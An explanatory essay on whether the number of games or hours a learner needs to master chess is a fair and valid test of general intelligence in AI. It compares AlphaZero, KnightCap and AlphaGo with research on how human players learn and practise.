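# Is the speed at which people learn chess a fair test of general intelligence in AI?

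## The argument from chess

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used chess as a testing ground since the 1950s, when a beginner could beat the first programs. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and free programs on ordinary computers now reliably beat the best human players. The remaining argument is about how machines reached this level, and whether a learner that needs an enormous amount of practice can count as intelligent in the way that a person does.

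The everyday argument is that a person learns chess from a few books and a modest number of games, while a machine learner needs thousands or millions of games. The machine therefore lacks general intelligence, the ability to learn and do well across a very wide range of tasks, however well it ends up playing. Mind Matters (2022), a site for commentary on natural and artificial intelligence, explained the intuition by comparing a child who has a natural knack for chess with someone who wins after a lifetime spent on the game. The child impresses us more, it argued, because we admire efficiency.

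The argument is about what researchers call sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A sample, or unit of experience, can be a game, a position, a move or a page of text, so a figure for sample efficiency means very little without its unit.

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. People learn chess from little experience.
2. Machine learners need vastly more experience to learn it.
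3. The comparison puts people and machines on equal terms.
4. Efficient learning is what general intelligence is, or a large part of it.
5. Efficiency in one narrow domain indicates efficiency in general.

The conclusion is that machines which learn chess slowly lack general intelligence.

The strength of the conclusion depends on which side of the "or" in premise 4 is true. François Chollet took the strong reading in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If efficient learning is only a large part of general intelligence, the argument shows that machines lack something important, but not that they lack general intelligence altogether. Premise 5 generalizes from chess to everything else, and it has to be true of machines in particular. Even if people who learn chess quickly also learn other things quickly, a program that learns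 chess slowly might still learn something else quickly.

### How a chess program learns

A chess program can be strong without learning much. Deep Blue's engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote most of its chess knowledge into an evaluation function, a formula that scores any position as a single number. The machine looked ahead through possible moves, at 200 million positions a second, and chose the line that led to the best score. No machine can search every line to its end. The Conversation's *If machines can beat us at games* gives an estimate of 10^120 possible games of chess, so the program has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached.

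Reinforcement learning replaces the handwritten judgement with trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward signal such as a win or a loss, and adjusts itself to win more often. In self-play, it learns from games against itself. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, combines both methods with search. It starts with the rules of chess and a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, whose settings (the parameters) are random. For any position, the network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each legal move. The program uses these to guide its search, chooses a move based on the search results, and repeats this for both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the estimates closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the search results. The improved network makes the search better, which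 produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* lists the program Stockfish at 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2839. At face value that gap of 706 points would leave Carlsen with fewer than two points from a hundred games. The face value is a little suspect, since engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and the two scales do not line up exactly. And a rating contains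 no information about the practice behind it. A judgement of sample efficiency needs both numbers, the strength and the experience it took to get there.

The AI systems that most people now use are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in very large amounts of text. Chess makes up a small part of that text, in the form of rules, manuals and game records. Developers then train the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. After training, the model can still adapt to a new task from material in its input without any change to its stored parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. The "machine learners" of premise 2 could therefore be networks like AlphaZero's, trained only on chess, or language models trained on a large share of the internet,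 and the number of samples is very different for the two.

### Lee Sedol's games and a teenager's driving lessons

Cognitive scientists compared how quickly people and machines learn Go before AlphaZero had played any chess. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked at AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo first learned from 28.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between human experts, and then played 30 million games against itself. Before the match, DeepMind repeated the retraining several times against successively stronger versions of the program, so AlphaGo had in effect learned from 100 million games or more. Lee had probably played around 50,000 in his life. That is at least 2,000 games for each one Lee played, and Lake and colleagues thought it impressive that he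 could compete at all. These counts exclude what a professional learns from teachers and from studying other people's games.

Their other example is the Atari video game Frostbite. An earlier DeepMind program played for about 924 hours and a professional gamer played for about two, yet the program scored less than a tenth as well. Later variants closed most of the gap in score, but they also needed far more play than the gamer.

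Lake and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from all this than the chess argument does. They held that such systems learn and think differently from people, and they proposed ingredients that might make machines learn faster, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. They also granted that people bring rich prior knowledge to any new game. In their view, this knowledge explains why people learn so quickly, and machines should have something like it.

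A later post on the decision research blog Decision Science News, *A chess computer learned from scratch and surpassed human knowledge*, compared how many games a person and AlphaZero played to become strong at chess. It took a child who becomes a grandmaster before the age of 15 and assumed, as a deliberate overestimate, 100 games a day for ten years, or 365,000 games. AlphaZero had played about 20 million games, some 55 times as many, when it overtook Stockfish, then a leading program. The post added that people get coaching, which gives them strategies that others have refined over millions of games. It did not dwell on the difference in skill between a grandmaster and AlphaZero at that point. Stockfish was already far stronger than any grandmaster, so AlphaZero must have needed fewer than 20 million games to reach grandmaster strength.

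AlphaZero looks like a fast learner if we count hours but a slow one if we count games, so the choice of unit can reverse the argument. LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025) counts hours and suggests that general AI may be closer than most people believe, because AlphaZero taught itself more about chess in four hours than humans had found out in 1,500 years. But AlphaZero played the 20 million games in those four hours, and it ran on very powerful hardware. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand, quoted by Decision Science News, compared the four hours to running his laptop for a couple of decades.

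The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel generalized the argument beyond games in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He starts from premise 4 ("One definition of intelligence is sample efficiency") and applies it to language and driving. A person who hears and sees some 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is right for the top of that range; at ten trillion tokens it is still 50,000-fold. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that, even counting 16 years of physical experience, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

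Patel answers the charge of unfairness by distinguishing total sample efficiency, which counts all experience since the learner began, from marginal sample efficiency, which counts only the experience added for a new skill. Even if one excuses the trillions of training tokens as the machine's way of catching up with evolution and childhood, Patel argues, a language model still needs the work of hundreds of human experts for each new skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. This argument is stronger than the raw ratios because it compares learners who both already know a great deal. However, it applies to skills that developers train into a model's parameters, and leaves open how quickly a model can learn something in context.

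### Less efficient, less intelligent, bound to stay behind

People who cite these figures often conflate three claims that need different support. The first is that current machines learn less efficiently than people, which can be tested by measurement once somebody has fixed the unit, the level of skill and the starting point. The second is that these machines are less intelligent than people, which also requires a definition of intelligence. The third is that machines will stay behind, which is a forecast that depends on what researchers or their machines invent next.

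Patel came to expect AI to overtake people within a few years without giving up the view that machines learn less efficiently and are less general than people. The June essay argued that making current models bigger would not be enough to close the gap. It allowed that machines might be worth the money even if they learn inefficiently, since a company can spread the cost of one training run over billions of uses. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still considered rapid mastery of unfamiliar video games one of the key differences between people and current AIs. Patel described OpenAI's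 GPT-6 as a "narrow intelligence" that could solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but could not do a video editor's job.

Others disagree about what the same gap means for the future of AI. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which argues that most of the gap disappears under a fairer comparison, describes two of these views. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reads the gap as a sign that much better learning algorithms remain to be found, and guesses that human-level AI could then run on a single gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads it as a sign that general AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it. Both think current methods lack something fundamental. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI might close the gap itself, since AI systems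 that become very good at AI research could design an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. Nobody has yet shown that they can, but the possibility means that slow learning now is not enough to show that AI will stay behind.

### Fair tests and valid tests

Using the speed of learning chess as a sign of general intelligence treats it as a benchmark, a standard test whose score people use to measure some ability. A good benchmark must be both fair and valid, and a test can easily be one without the other.

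A fair test gives people and AI systems equal conditions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing the two, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that both get the same tasks, instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools, and that the systems cannot have seen the test items before. Unequal conditions can make an ability look weaker or stronger than it is. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a person or machine does on a given test, and competence, what it is capable of. A poor score may come from how the test was given rather than from a lack of competence.

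These rules equalise conditions during the test. The chess argument is about learning, so preparation before the test matters too, and a person and a program can play under the same conditions after very different preparation. Premise 3 is therefore harder to satisfy than the ordinary rules of fair testing.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use intelligence as an example in *Measuring what Matters*. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers need a stand-in. The better a benchmark's score supports claims about what it stands in for, the higher its construct validity. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. A lack of validity can be hard to see from one test alone. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings of models across 56 benchmarks. Rankings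 by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other tests of bias. Even if every model answered the same questions under the same conditions, the score could still mostly reflect reasoning rather than bias. A valid test can also be unfair, as an algebra exam printed in English is to a candidate who reads only Korean.

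Premise 3 is therefore a claim about fairness, and premises 4 and 5 are claims about validity. A race to learn chess could be held on perfectly equal terms and still provide little evidence about general intelligence. Chollet grants that people draw on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play chess, but finds no clear path back from skill at chess to those general abilities. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, makes a similar point about AlphaZero. The same method mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but it produced three separately trained systems, and the network trained for Go cannot play chess. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in Quanta Magazine (2018), doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over readily to other problems, because games are so unusual. If he is right, the same doubt applies to slow learning,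 and a machine's slowness at chess is weak evidence about how fast it would learn anything else.

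## How quickly people learn rules and how slowly they master chess

Premise 1 is that people learn chess from little experience. "Learning chess" can mean knowing the rules, playing sensibly, or playing at master level, which begins at 2200 Elo. People learn rules very quickly and play simple new games sensibly almost as quickly. But the masters psychologists have surveyed took about 11,000 hours on average to reach master level.

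### Learning rules by being told

Most people learn the rules of a game because somebody explains them. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews research on people's ability to learn a new task from instructions, typically at the first attempt. In one of its examples, a newcomer to checkers who is told how the pieces move, and that the aim is to capture the opponent's pieces, can start playing straight away. Someone learning from rewards alone would move pieces more or less at random until an instructor rewarded a legal move and, eventually, a win.

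Instructions work quickly because they remove the need to search. Suppose a task pairs one of four pictures with one of four responses, which makes sixteen possible pairings. A learner who gets only feedback may have to try all sixteen, but the instruction "point left when you see a hollow diamond" identifies the right one immediately. A sentence can also cover cases the learner has never met. Someone who learns from examples to lift a red dotted hat and then a red dotted shirt may conclude that the task is to lift red dotted clothes, and will need to see a red striped shoe and a red ball to learn that any red object will do. The rule that a bishop moves along diagonals covers every bishop in every position, so people don't have to work it out by watching thousands of games.

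Measuring this ability requires a large supply of new tasks, since a task stops being new once a person has done it. In 2010, Cole and another group of collaborators created 64 tasks by combining twelve simple rules, three at a time. One task was to press the left index finger if the answer to "Is it sweet?" was the same for two words, such as "grape" and "apple". People got about 90% right on their first try. Macaque monkeys in another laboratory took about 20 trials to reach 90% on much simpler pairings of pictures and eye movements, even after months of training on the general form of the task. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, followed new spoken requests such as "Knife the sweet potatoes" more than two-thirds of the time.

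However, the people in these experiments already knew what "sweet", "same" and "left" meant. The instructions only told them how to combine these ideas, so 90% on the first attempt measures how fast people recombine what they know. Practice still helped in *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning*, where people did clearly worse on 60 new tasks than on four practised ones built from the same rules.

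People are much less impressive when nobody tells them the rules. In *Schema-based predictive eye movements support sequential memory encoding*, people watched circles appear one by one on a grid and tried to remember the order. The circles were moves from four-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe. After 30 sequences, 14 of 19 people tested online and 13 of 16 tested in person had neither suspected a game nor guessed its rules. They had no reason to look for a game, so this is weak evidence about how well people could infer rules if they tried. But it does suggest that much of the human advantage in learning rules comes from being able to use an explanation.

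Alan Turing expected machines to benefit in the same way. In a 1950 paper that Cole and colleagues quote, he argued that a machine able to obey orders in some symbolic language would need far fewer punishments and rewards to learn. AlphaZero doesn't have to learn the rules at all, because it starts with them. The difference in sample efficiency that the chess argument relies on must therefore come from what happens after both the person and the program know the rules.

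### Playing sensibly in the first game

Knowing the rules does not tell a player which legal move to choose. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose moves in games they have never played. They put together 121 two-player board games, most of them unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe. Some had bigger boards, some let one player move twice at the start, and in some the first player to complete a line lost.

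In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of these games against each other, playing each game once. The researchers then tested which of three models best predicted the 9,892 moves they made. The simplest model moved at random. A model of expert play looked about five moves ahead and scored positions with a fairly sophisticated formula. The third, called the Intuitive Gamer, looked only one move ahead. It favoured moves that brought its own line closer to completion or blocked the opponent's, with some randomness in the choice. The Intuitive Gamer best predicted people's moves in 37 of the 41 games.

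People could also judge games before playing them. Another 238 participants read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely the first player was to win. For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, and people's estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in those results.

This strongly supports premise 1 as far as sensible play is concerned. But the standard is modest, since the opponents were also beginners and the model that best fits their play looks only one move ahead. The games also belonged to a family that almost everyone knows from childhood. Collins and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same account would hold for chess or Go, where a newcomer cannot just count pieces in a row.

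Improvement after the first game takes repetition, and the best estimates of how much come from schoolwork. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) used over a million observations from 27 datasets covering school and college subjects. It divided the subjects into small skills and estimated how much a student's chance of answering correctly rose after each practice opportunity, meaning one attempt followed by instruction on any errors. After lectures and reading, students got only about 65% of answers right. This starting level varied a good deal between students, but the improvement per opportunity varied remarkably little. KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners* summarises the finding as advice to practise, listen to feedback, and repeat about seven times.

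*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, confirmed this pattern in a large and diverse sample of students using educational software. Similarly, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course and found that students' starting knowledge varied strongly, while their learning rate hardly depended on how well prepared they were in mathematics.

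In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the measure leaves out whatever students learn from the initial lesson. One student might take in most of a lecture and need very little practice, while another takes in almost nothing and needs a lot, and the calculation could still give them the same learning rate. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that fast learners do not exist. It also matters for chess, because "a few books" is the kind of initial instruction that the measure leaves out. The learning conditions were also unusually good. Koedinger said in Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner* that the systems kept students active and gave them immediate feedback, whereas a chess player often finds out that a move was bad twenty moves later, or never.

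### The curve from beginner to club player

New chess players usually start at a rating of about 800, while an average tournament player has about 1500. By the formula for expected scores, the beginner would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the average player. Magnus Carlsen would do about as well against Stockfish. A master at 2200 is another 700 points above the average player.

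Progress along this scale slows with practice, as it does in many skills. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports on Chinese pupils who practised recognising musical pitches. Their average share of correct answers rose by 2.3 percentage points between the first attempt and the third, from 65.6% to 67.9%. The same gain later took 25 attempts, with the average rising from 70.4% at the fifth attempt to 72.7% at the thirtieth.

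Psychologists often describe such curves with the power law of practice. Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014), in *Playing off the curve*, write it for chess as

rating = *A* − *B* × *T*^(−*C*),

where *T* is the number of years of tournament play, *A* is the rating that the player approaches but never quite reaches, *B* is the distance still to go in the first year, and *C* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Their example uses *A* = 2200, *B* = 1000 and *C* = 0.3. In the first year, *T*^(−0.3) is 1, so the rating is 2200 − 1000 = 1200. In the second year, 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81, and the rating is 1388. The third year brings it to 1481. The player gained 188 points in one year and 93 in the next.

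With these numbers, the player has to multiply the years of practice by ten to halve the remaining distance to 2200. The player reaches 1699 after ten years and would need more than 200 years to reach 2000.

The main rival to the power law is an exponential curve, in which the player closes the same fraction of the remaining distance every year. Its formula is rating = *A* − *B* × e^(−*CT*). With the example values of *A* = 1830, *B* = 790 and *C* = 0.18, that fraction is about 16%. The two curves look similar over a career, but they disagree about the early years:

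| Year of tournament play | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1170 |
| 2 | 1388 | 1279 |
| 3 | 1481 | 1370 |
| 5 | 1583 | 1509 |
| 10 | 1699 | 1699 |
| 20 | 1793 | 1808 |

Gaschler and colleagues tested the power law and the exponential curve against the records of 1,383 German players who entered tournaments between the ages of 6 and 20 and played in each of the next ten years. The exponential curve fitted the first five years better for 88% of the players and predicted the later years better for 62%. The power law may be well known partly because of averaging. Fast learners level off early and slow ones keep improving, so the average of many exponential curves has a long tail that looks like a power law even if no individual follows one. When other researchers re-analysed 40 sets of practice data person by person, the exponential curve fitted better in 33 of them.

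Many of the German players fitted neither curve. Both formulas imply that the first years bring the biggest gains, but only the third of players who improved most at the start followed that pattern. The others began slowly and sped up, and some even lost a few points in their first years. Children who started young were especially likely to speed up after a few years. They were playing more tournaments by then, but they also gained more per tournament game, so the extra play doesn't fully explain the change. Gaschler and colleagues suggest that children get better at learning itself, for example by organising their own practice or reading foreign chess material. Children who start young can therefore look like slow learners for several years, and a test that stopped after a year or two would underrate quite a few future strong players.

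### Eleven thousand hours

*The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) provides the best-known data on how long mastery takes. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 104 players from chess clubs and tournaments in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year of their chess careers, players reported how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had spent playing or studying with others. The researchers multiplied these figures by 52 and added them up to get each player's total hours. They also used old rating lists to find when 34 of the players had reached a rating of 2200.

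These 34 players needed 11,053 hours on average to become masters. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. The range was even wider for study alone, from 728 to 16,120 hours. Some other players put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

To compare these hours with a program's experience, we have to convert them into games. On average, the masters had spent 6,727 of their hours with other players. A standard game at three minutes a move takes four hours if each side makes forty moves, and a speed game lasts at most ten minutes. In that time, the masters could have played about 1,700 standard games each, or around 40,000 speed games. The actual number is presumably in between, since the hours include lessons and joint analysis. Even 40,000 is far below the 365,000 games that Decision Science News allowed its hypothetical young grandmaster.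 The argument from chess is right that human masters play few games by the standards of self-play programs, but it leaves out their thousands of hours of study.

During these hours, players seem to acquire largely a stock of patterns. In a classic experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master remembered the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. Chase and Simon concluded that experts store many small configurations of pieces, called chunks, some of which come with information about which moves are likely to be good. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reports that Simon and a later co-author, Gilmartin, estimated that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. A more recent estimate is 300,000.

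These numbers are rough because researchers got them by simulating the memory task on a computer. Spread over 11,000 hours, they come to between one and 27 new patterns an hour, although this mixes pattern estimates for grandmasters with hours for masters. That is quick learning if each pattern takes only one or two encounters to remember. But players still have to learn a very large number of patterns one by one, which is why explanation helps much less here than it does with the rules.

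Chassy and Gobet tried to measure one part of this knowledge more directly, the standard opening sequences that players learn. They compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known openings and noted when each player first departed from it. Stronger players followed known openings for longer. Combining this with an assumption about how many good alternatives there are at each move, they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The method does not distinguish players who leave a known line on purpose, to surprise an opponent, from those who have forgotten it, so the figure is little more than a rough indication of scale.

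### Can players remember how much they practised?

The Buenos Aires figures depend on people's memories of how they spent their weeks, sometimes decades earlier. Other researchers have asked musicians and athletes for such estimates twice and compared the answers. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports that the reliability of these estimates is usually between 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is decent, but it shows only that people are consistent, since a player could exaggerate by the same amount both times.

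The averages could therefore be quite wrong. Reporting errors are less likely to explain the whole range of nearly eight to one. For everyone to have needed the same amount of practice, the fastest player's total would have to be underreported by a factor of 2.8 and the slowest player's overreported by the same factor. Errors do tend to be larger at the extremes, because a player who forgot a lot of practice is more likely to appear to be the fastest. The real range is probably somewhat narrower than the reported one, but still wide.

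Gobet and Campitelli also point out that their data cannot show what causes what. Players who win may practise more because winning is fun.

### The dispute over deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues proposed in 1993 that differences in expert performance come largely from differences in deliberate practice, meaning effortful practice designed to improve specific aspects of performance. They thought innate talent mattered little, except for physical traits such as height. If they were right, chess players who reached the same level should have done similar amounts of deliberate practice.

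Neil Charness and his colleagues found good evidence that practice is important in chess. They counted hours of serious solitary study, which included working through books, magazines, databases and postal games. These hours had a correlation of 0.60 with chess rating in their 1996 study and about 0.5 in two samples published in 2005. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* adds that solitary study still predicted skill after Charness's team accounted for other kinds of practice, while tournament play had mostly weak effects. In Buenos Aires, the correlation for solitary study was lower, at 0.42. Practice with others had a slightly higher correlation there (0.54), though the difference was too small to be reliable.

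A correlation of 0.42 means that solitary practice accounts for about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.42 squared). Hambrick and colleagues pooled six studies of chess and found an average correlation of 0.49. After they corrected for measurement error, practice explained 34% of the variation. They take this as evidence against Ericsson's claim that practice accounts for most of the difference.

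Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reply that critics have counted activities that are not deliberate practice. By the original definition, a qualified teacher designs deliberate practice for an individual student, who gets immediate feedback and tries again. When they dropped studies that did not meet their criteria from a large review of many fields, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correction for measurement error. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does not help much with chess, because most players study alone from books and databases. Ericsson and Harwell call this purposeful practice, a less effective kind. Hambrick and colleagues also note that Ericsson rejected the 2005 chess study as evidence after earlier praising it as the most compelling of its kind.

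The distribution of practice hours also counts against the strong version of the theory, that practice explains nearly all differences in chess skill. Campitelli (2015), in *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*, found that the most common amount of practice was between 5,000 and 7,500 hours for both masters and experts, the group just below them. About 3% of intermediate players, with ratings under 2000, had practised for more than 17,500 hours.

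Both camps accept that becoming a chess master takes a great deal of practice, but they disagree about why some people need much less of it than others. Whatever the reason, there is no single human learning speed to compare with a machine's when measuring sample efficiency. The result can change almost eightfold if we choose the fastest master in Buenos Aires instead of the slowest.

### Magnus Carlsen

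Carlsen learned the rules at 5, by his own account hardly played until he was 8, and became a grandmaster at 13. Gobet and Ereku (2014) use him in *Checkmate to deliberate practice* to test the claim that more practice always means more skill. In June 2014 Carlsen was 23 and was rated 2881, about 100 points above the average of the next ten players. He had been playing for 18 years, counting from when he learned the rules, and the other ten for almost 25 on average.

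This refutes the idea that the player with the most years of experience must be the best. It is weaker evidence about hours of training, because Gobet and Ereku did not know how much any of these players trained each week, and a young player with a good computer can train a lot in a year. They think it unlikely that Carlsen trained harder than his rivals, and mention that he preferred the kinds of training he enjoyed, whereas Ericsson described deliberate practice as typically not enjoyable. But an interview is weak evidence of how Carlsen spent his childhood.

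Even Carlsen, a good example of how fast people can learn, took about five years to go from his first serious practice to the grandmaster title. Sergey Karjakin earned the title even younger, at 12 years and 7 months, but he had started at 5. No one is known to have become a grandmaster with only a few books and a modest number of games.

### Starting young

The age at which people take up chess seriously also matters, mostly for reaching the highest levels. In Buenos Aires, about one in four players who were serious by age 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. The difference was much smaller for reaching a rating of 2000, which about 76% of early starters and 55% of late starters did. Early starters still had higher ratings when Gobet and Campitelli compared people with the same total practice.

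They suggest that younger brains may be more adaptable, or that children pay more attention to concrete patterns while adults look for abstract ones. The second idea would fit chess well, since the game rewards storing a huge number of patterns. The evidence for either is limited, since only a dozen players in the sample had both reached international level and reported when they became serious. Charness's team found no separate effect of starting age once they had accounted for hours of serious study. People who join a club at 9 may also differ from those who join at 20 in interest, parental support or ability, and nobody assigned them a starting age.

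If the effect of age is real, the comparison with machines is even odder, because the number of hours a person needs to master chess would depend on how old they were when they practiced.

### What a few books are worth

Books help people become good at chess. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2008) found that reading books and using game databases were important for reaching a high level, while playing against computer programs was not. *The impact of domain-specific experience on chess skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019), a re-analysis of Charness's data, found a correlation of 0.56 between players' ratings and the number of chess books they owned, nearly as high as the correlation between their ratings and their peak amount of study.

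Strong players own many chess books. In a sample of players from Buenos Aires, FIDE masters, who rank one step below international masters, owned 126 on average, and the three grandmasters owned 117. Owning a book is not the same as reading it, and keen players buy more books, so these averages are weak evidence of how much a single book helps. But "a few books" does not describe how titled players learned, or even how players without an international rating, the weakest group in the sample, did. On average, that group had a national rating of 1780, owned 24 chess books and reported more than 8,000 hours of practice.

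The person in the argument from chess is probably closest to the Germans who entered their first tournament between the ages of 18 and 20. They already had a rating of about 1300 by the end of their first year, so they must have learned a fair amount at home or at school. Over ten years they played only 180 tournament games on average, and Gaschler and colleagues give their average rating at the end as 1583, slightly better than the average tournament player. A player with that rating would be expected to score fewer than three points in a hundred games against a master.

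## How many games a chess program needs

Premise 2 is that machine learners need far more experience than people to learn chess. The usual evidence is AlphaZero, which played 44 million games against itself. But in the late 1990s, a program called KnightCap improved to about master strength in 308 games. These figures are compatible because the programs started with different knowledge and finished at very different levels.

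### AlphaZero's 44 million games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop in enough detail to follow a single move through it.

The network receives the position as a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board. Most record where each type of piece stands, now and in the previous seven positions, and a few record other information, such as castling rights. The network returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves and a number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

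The program then runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves that earlier simulations have examined, favouring those that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions on average, and that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations that went through it. It also mixes some noise into the network's probabilities, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates as bad.

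At the end of the game, the result *z* is −1, 0 or 1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + a small penalty on large parameters,

where *p* is the network's probability for a move, *π* is the share of simulations that went through it, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training reduces it by lowering the estimate for positions like this one. Suppose also that 60% of the simulations went through a move to which the network had given only 10%. Raising that probability reduces the second term.

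The network's first estimates are useless, so the only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine when a game is over and who has won. The network presumably learns about positions close to checkmate before earlier ones.

For chess, DeepMind updated AlphaZero's network 700,000 times, with 4,096 positions each time. It used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games, at 40 milliseconds a move, and 64 more to train the network. The whole run took nine hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and 300,000 updates, and the final version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. In a longer match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018).

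These results measure the network and the search together. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second on a machine with four chips, and the researchers gave it one second a move when they compared it with Stockfish during training. That is a hundred times as many positions per move as in the training games. The number of games a program needs to reach a given strength therefore depends on how long it searches for each move.

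### KnightCap's 308 games

In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver let a much more traditional chess program adjust its own evaluation function. KnightCap scored a position by adding up features, such as a bonus for castling or a penalty for doubled pawns, each multiplied by a weight. It searched ahead in the usual way, assuming that both sides would play the moves that scored best for them.

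The learning method compares the program's evaluations from one move to the next. If KnightCap rated its position as winning and its evaluation dropped a move later, the earlier evaluation was probably too optimistic, so the method changes the weights to lower it. Later changes count too, but each move of delay multiplies their influence by 0.7, so a change five moves further on has about 17% of the full influence. The method corrects the score of the position at the end of the best line the search found, because the evaluation came from that position.

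The researchers set all the weights to zero except the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen). They had KnightCap play people and other programs on a free internet chess server. In its first 25 games, with learning switched off, it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of about 1650. After 308 games and three days of learning, its rating was 2150. *TDLeaf(lambda)*, a companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives 2100 for the same number of games, which is within the margin of error of about 50 points. A repeat of the experiment took twice as long, partly because the program had too little memory for the first 500 games.

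KnightCap gained about 1.6 rating points per game. The Germans who entered their first tournament between 18 and 20 improved at about the same rate, gaining nearly 300 points over about 180 tournament games. The match is partly luck, since the German figure leaves out games they played outside tournaments and KnightCap's rating comes from fast online games. But it's hard to conclude from this evidence that KnightCap needed vastly more games than a person.

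KnightCap had a considerable head start, though. Before it had learned anything, its search prevented short-term tactical mistakes, so it could play at 1650 knowing only the values of the pieces. Its programmers had also chosen the features, so it only had to learn how much each one mattered. They made it ignore most improvements in its position that it hadn't predicted, so that it wouldn't learn to rely on its opponents' blunders.

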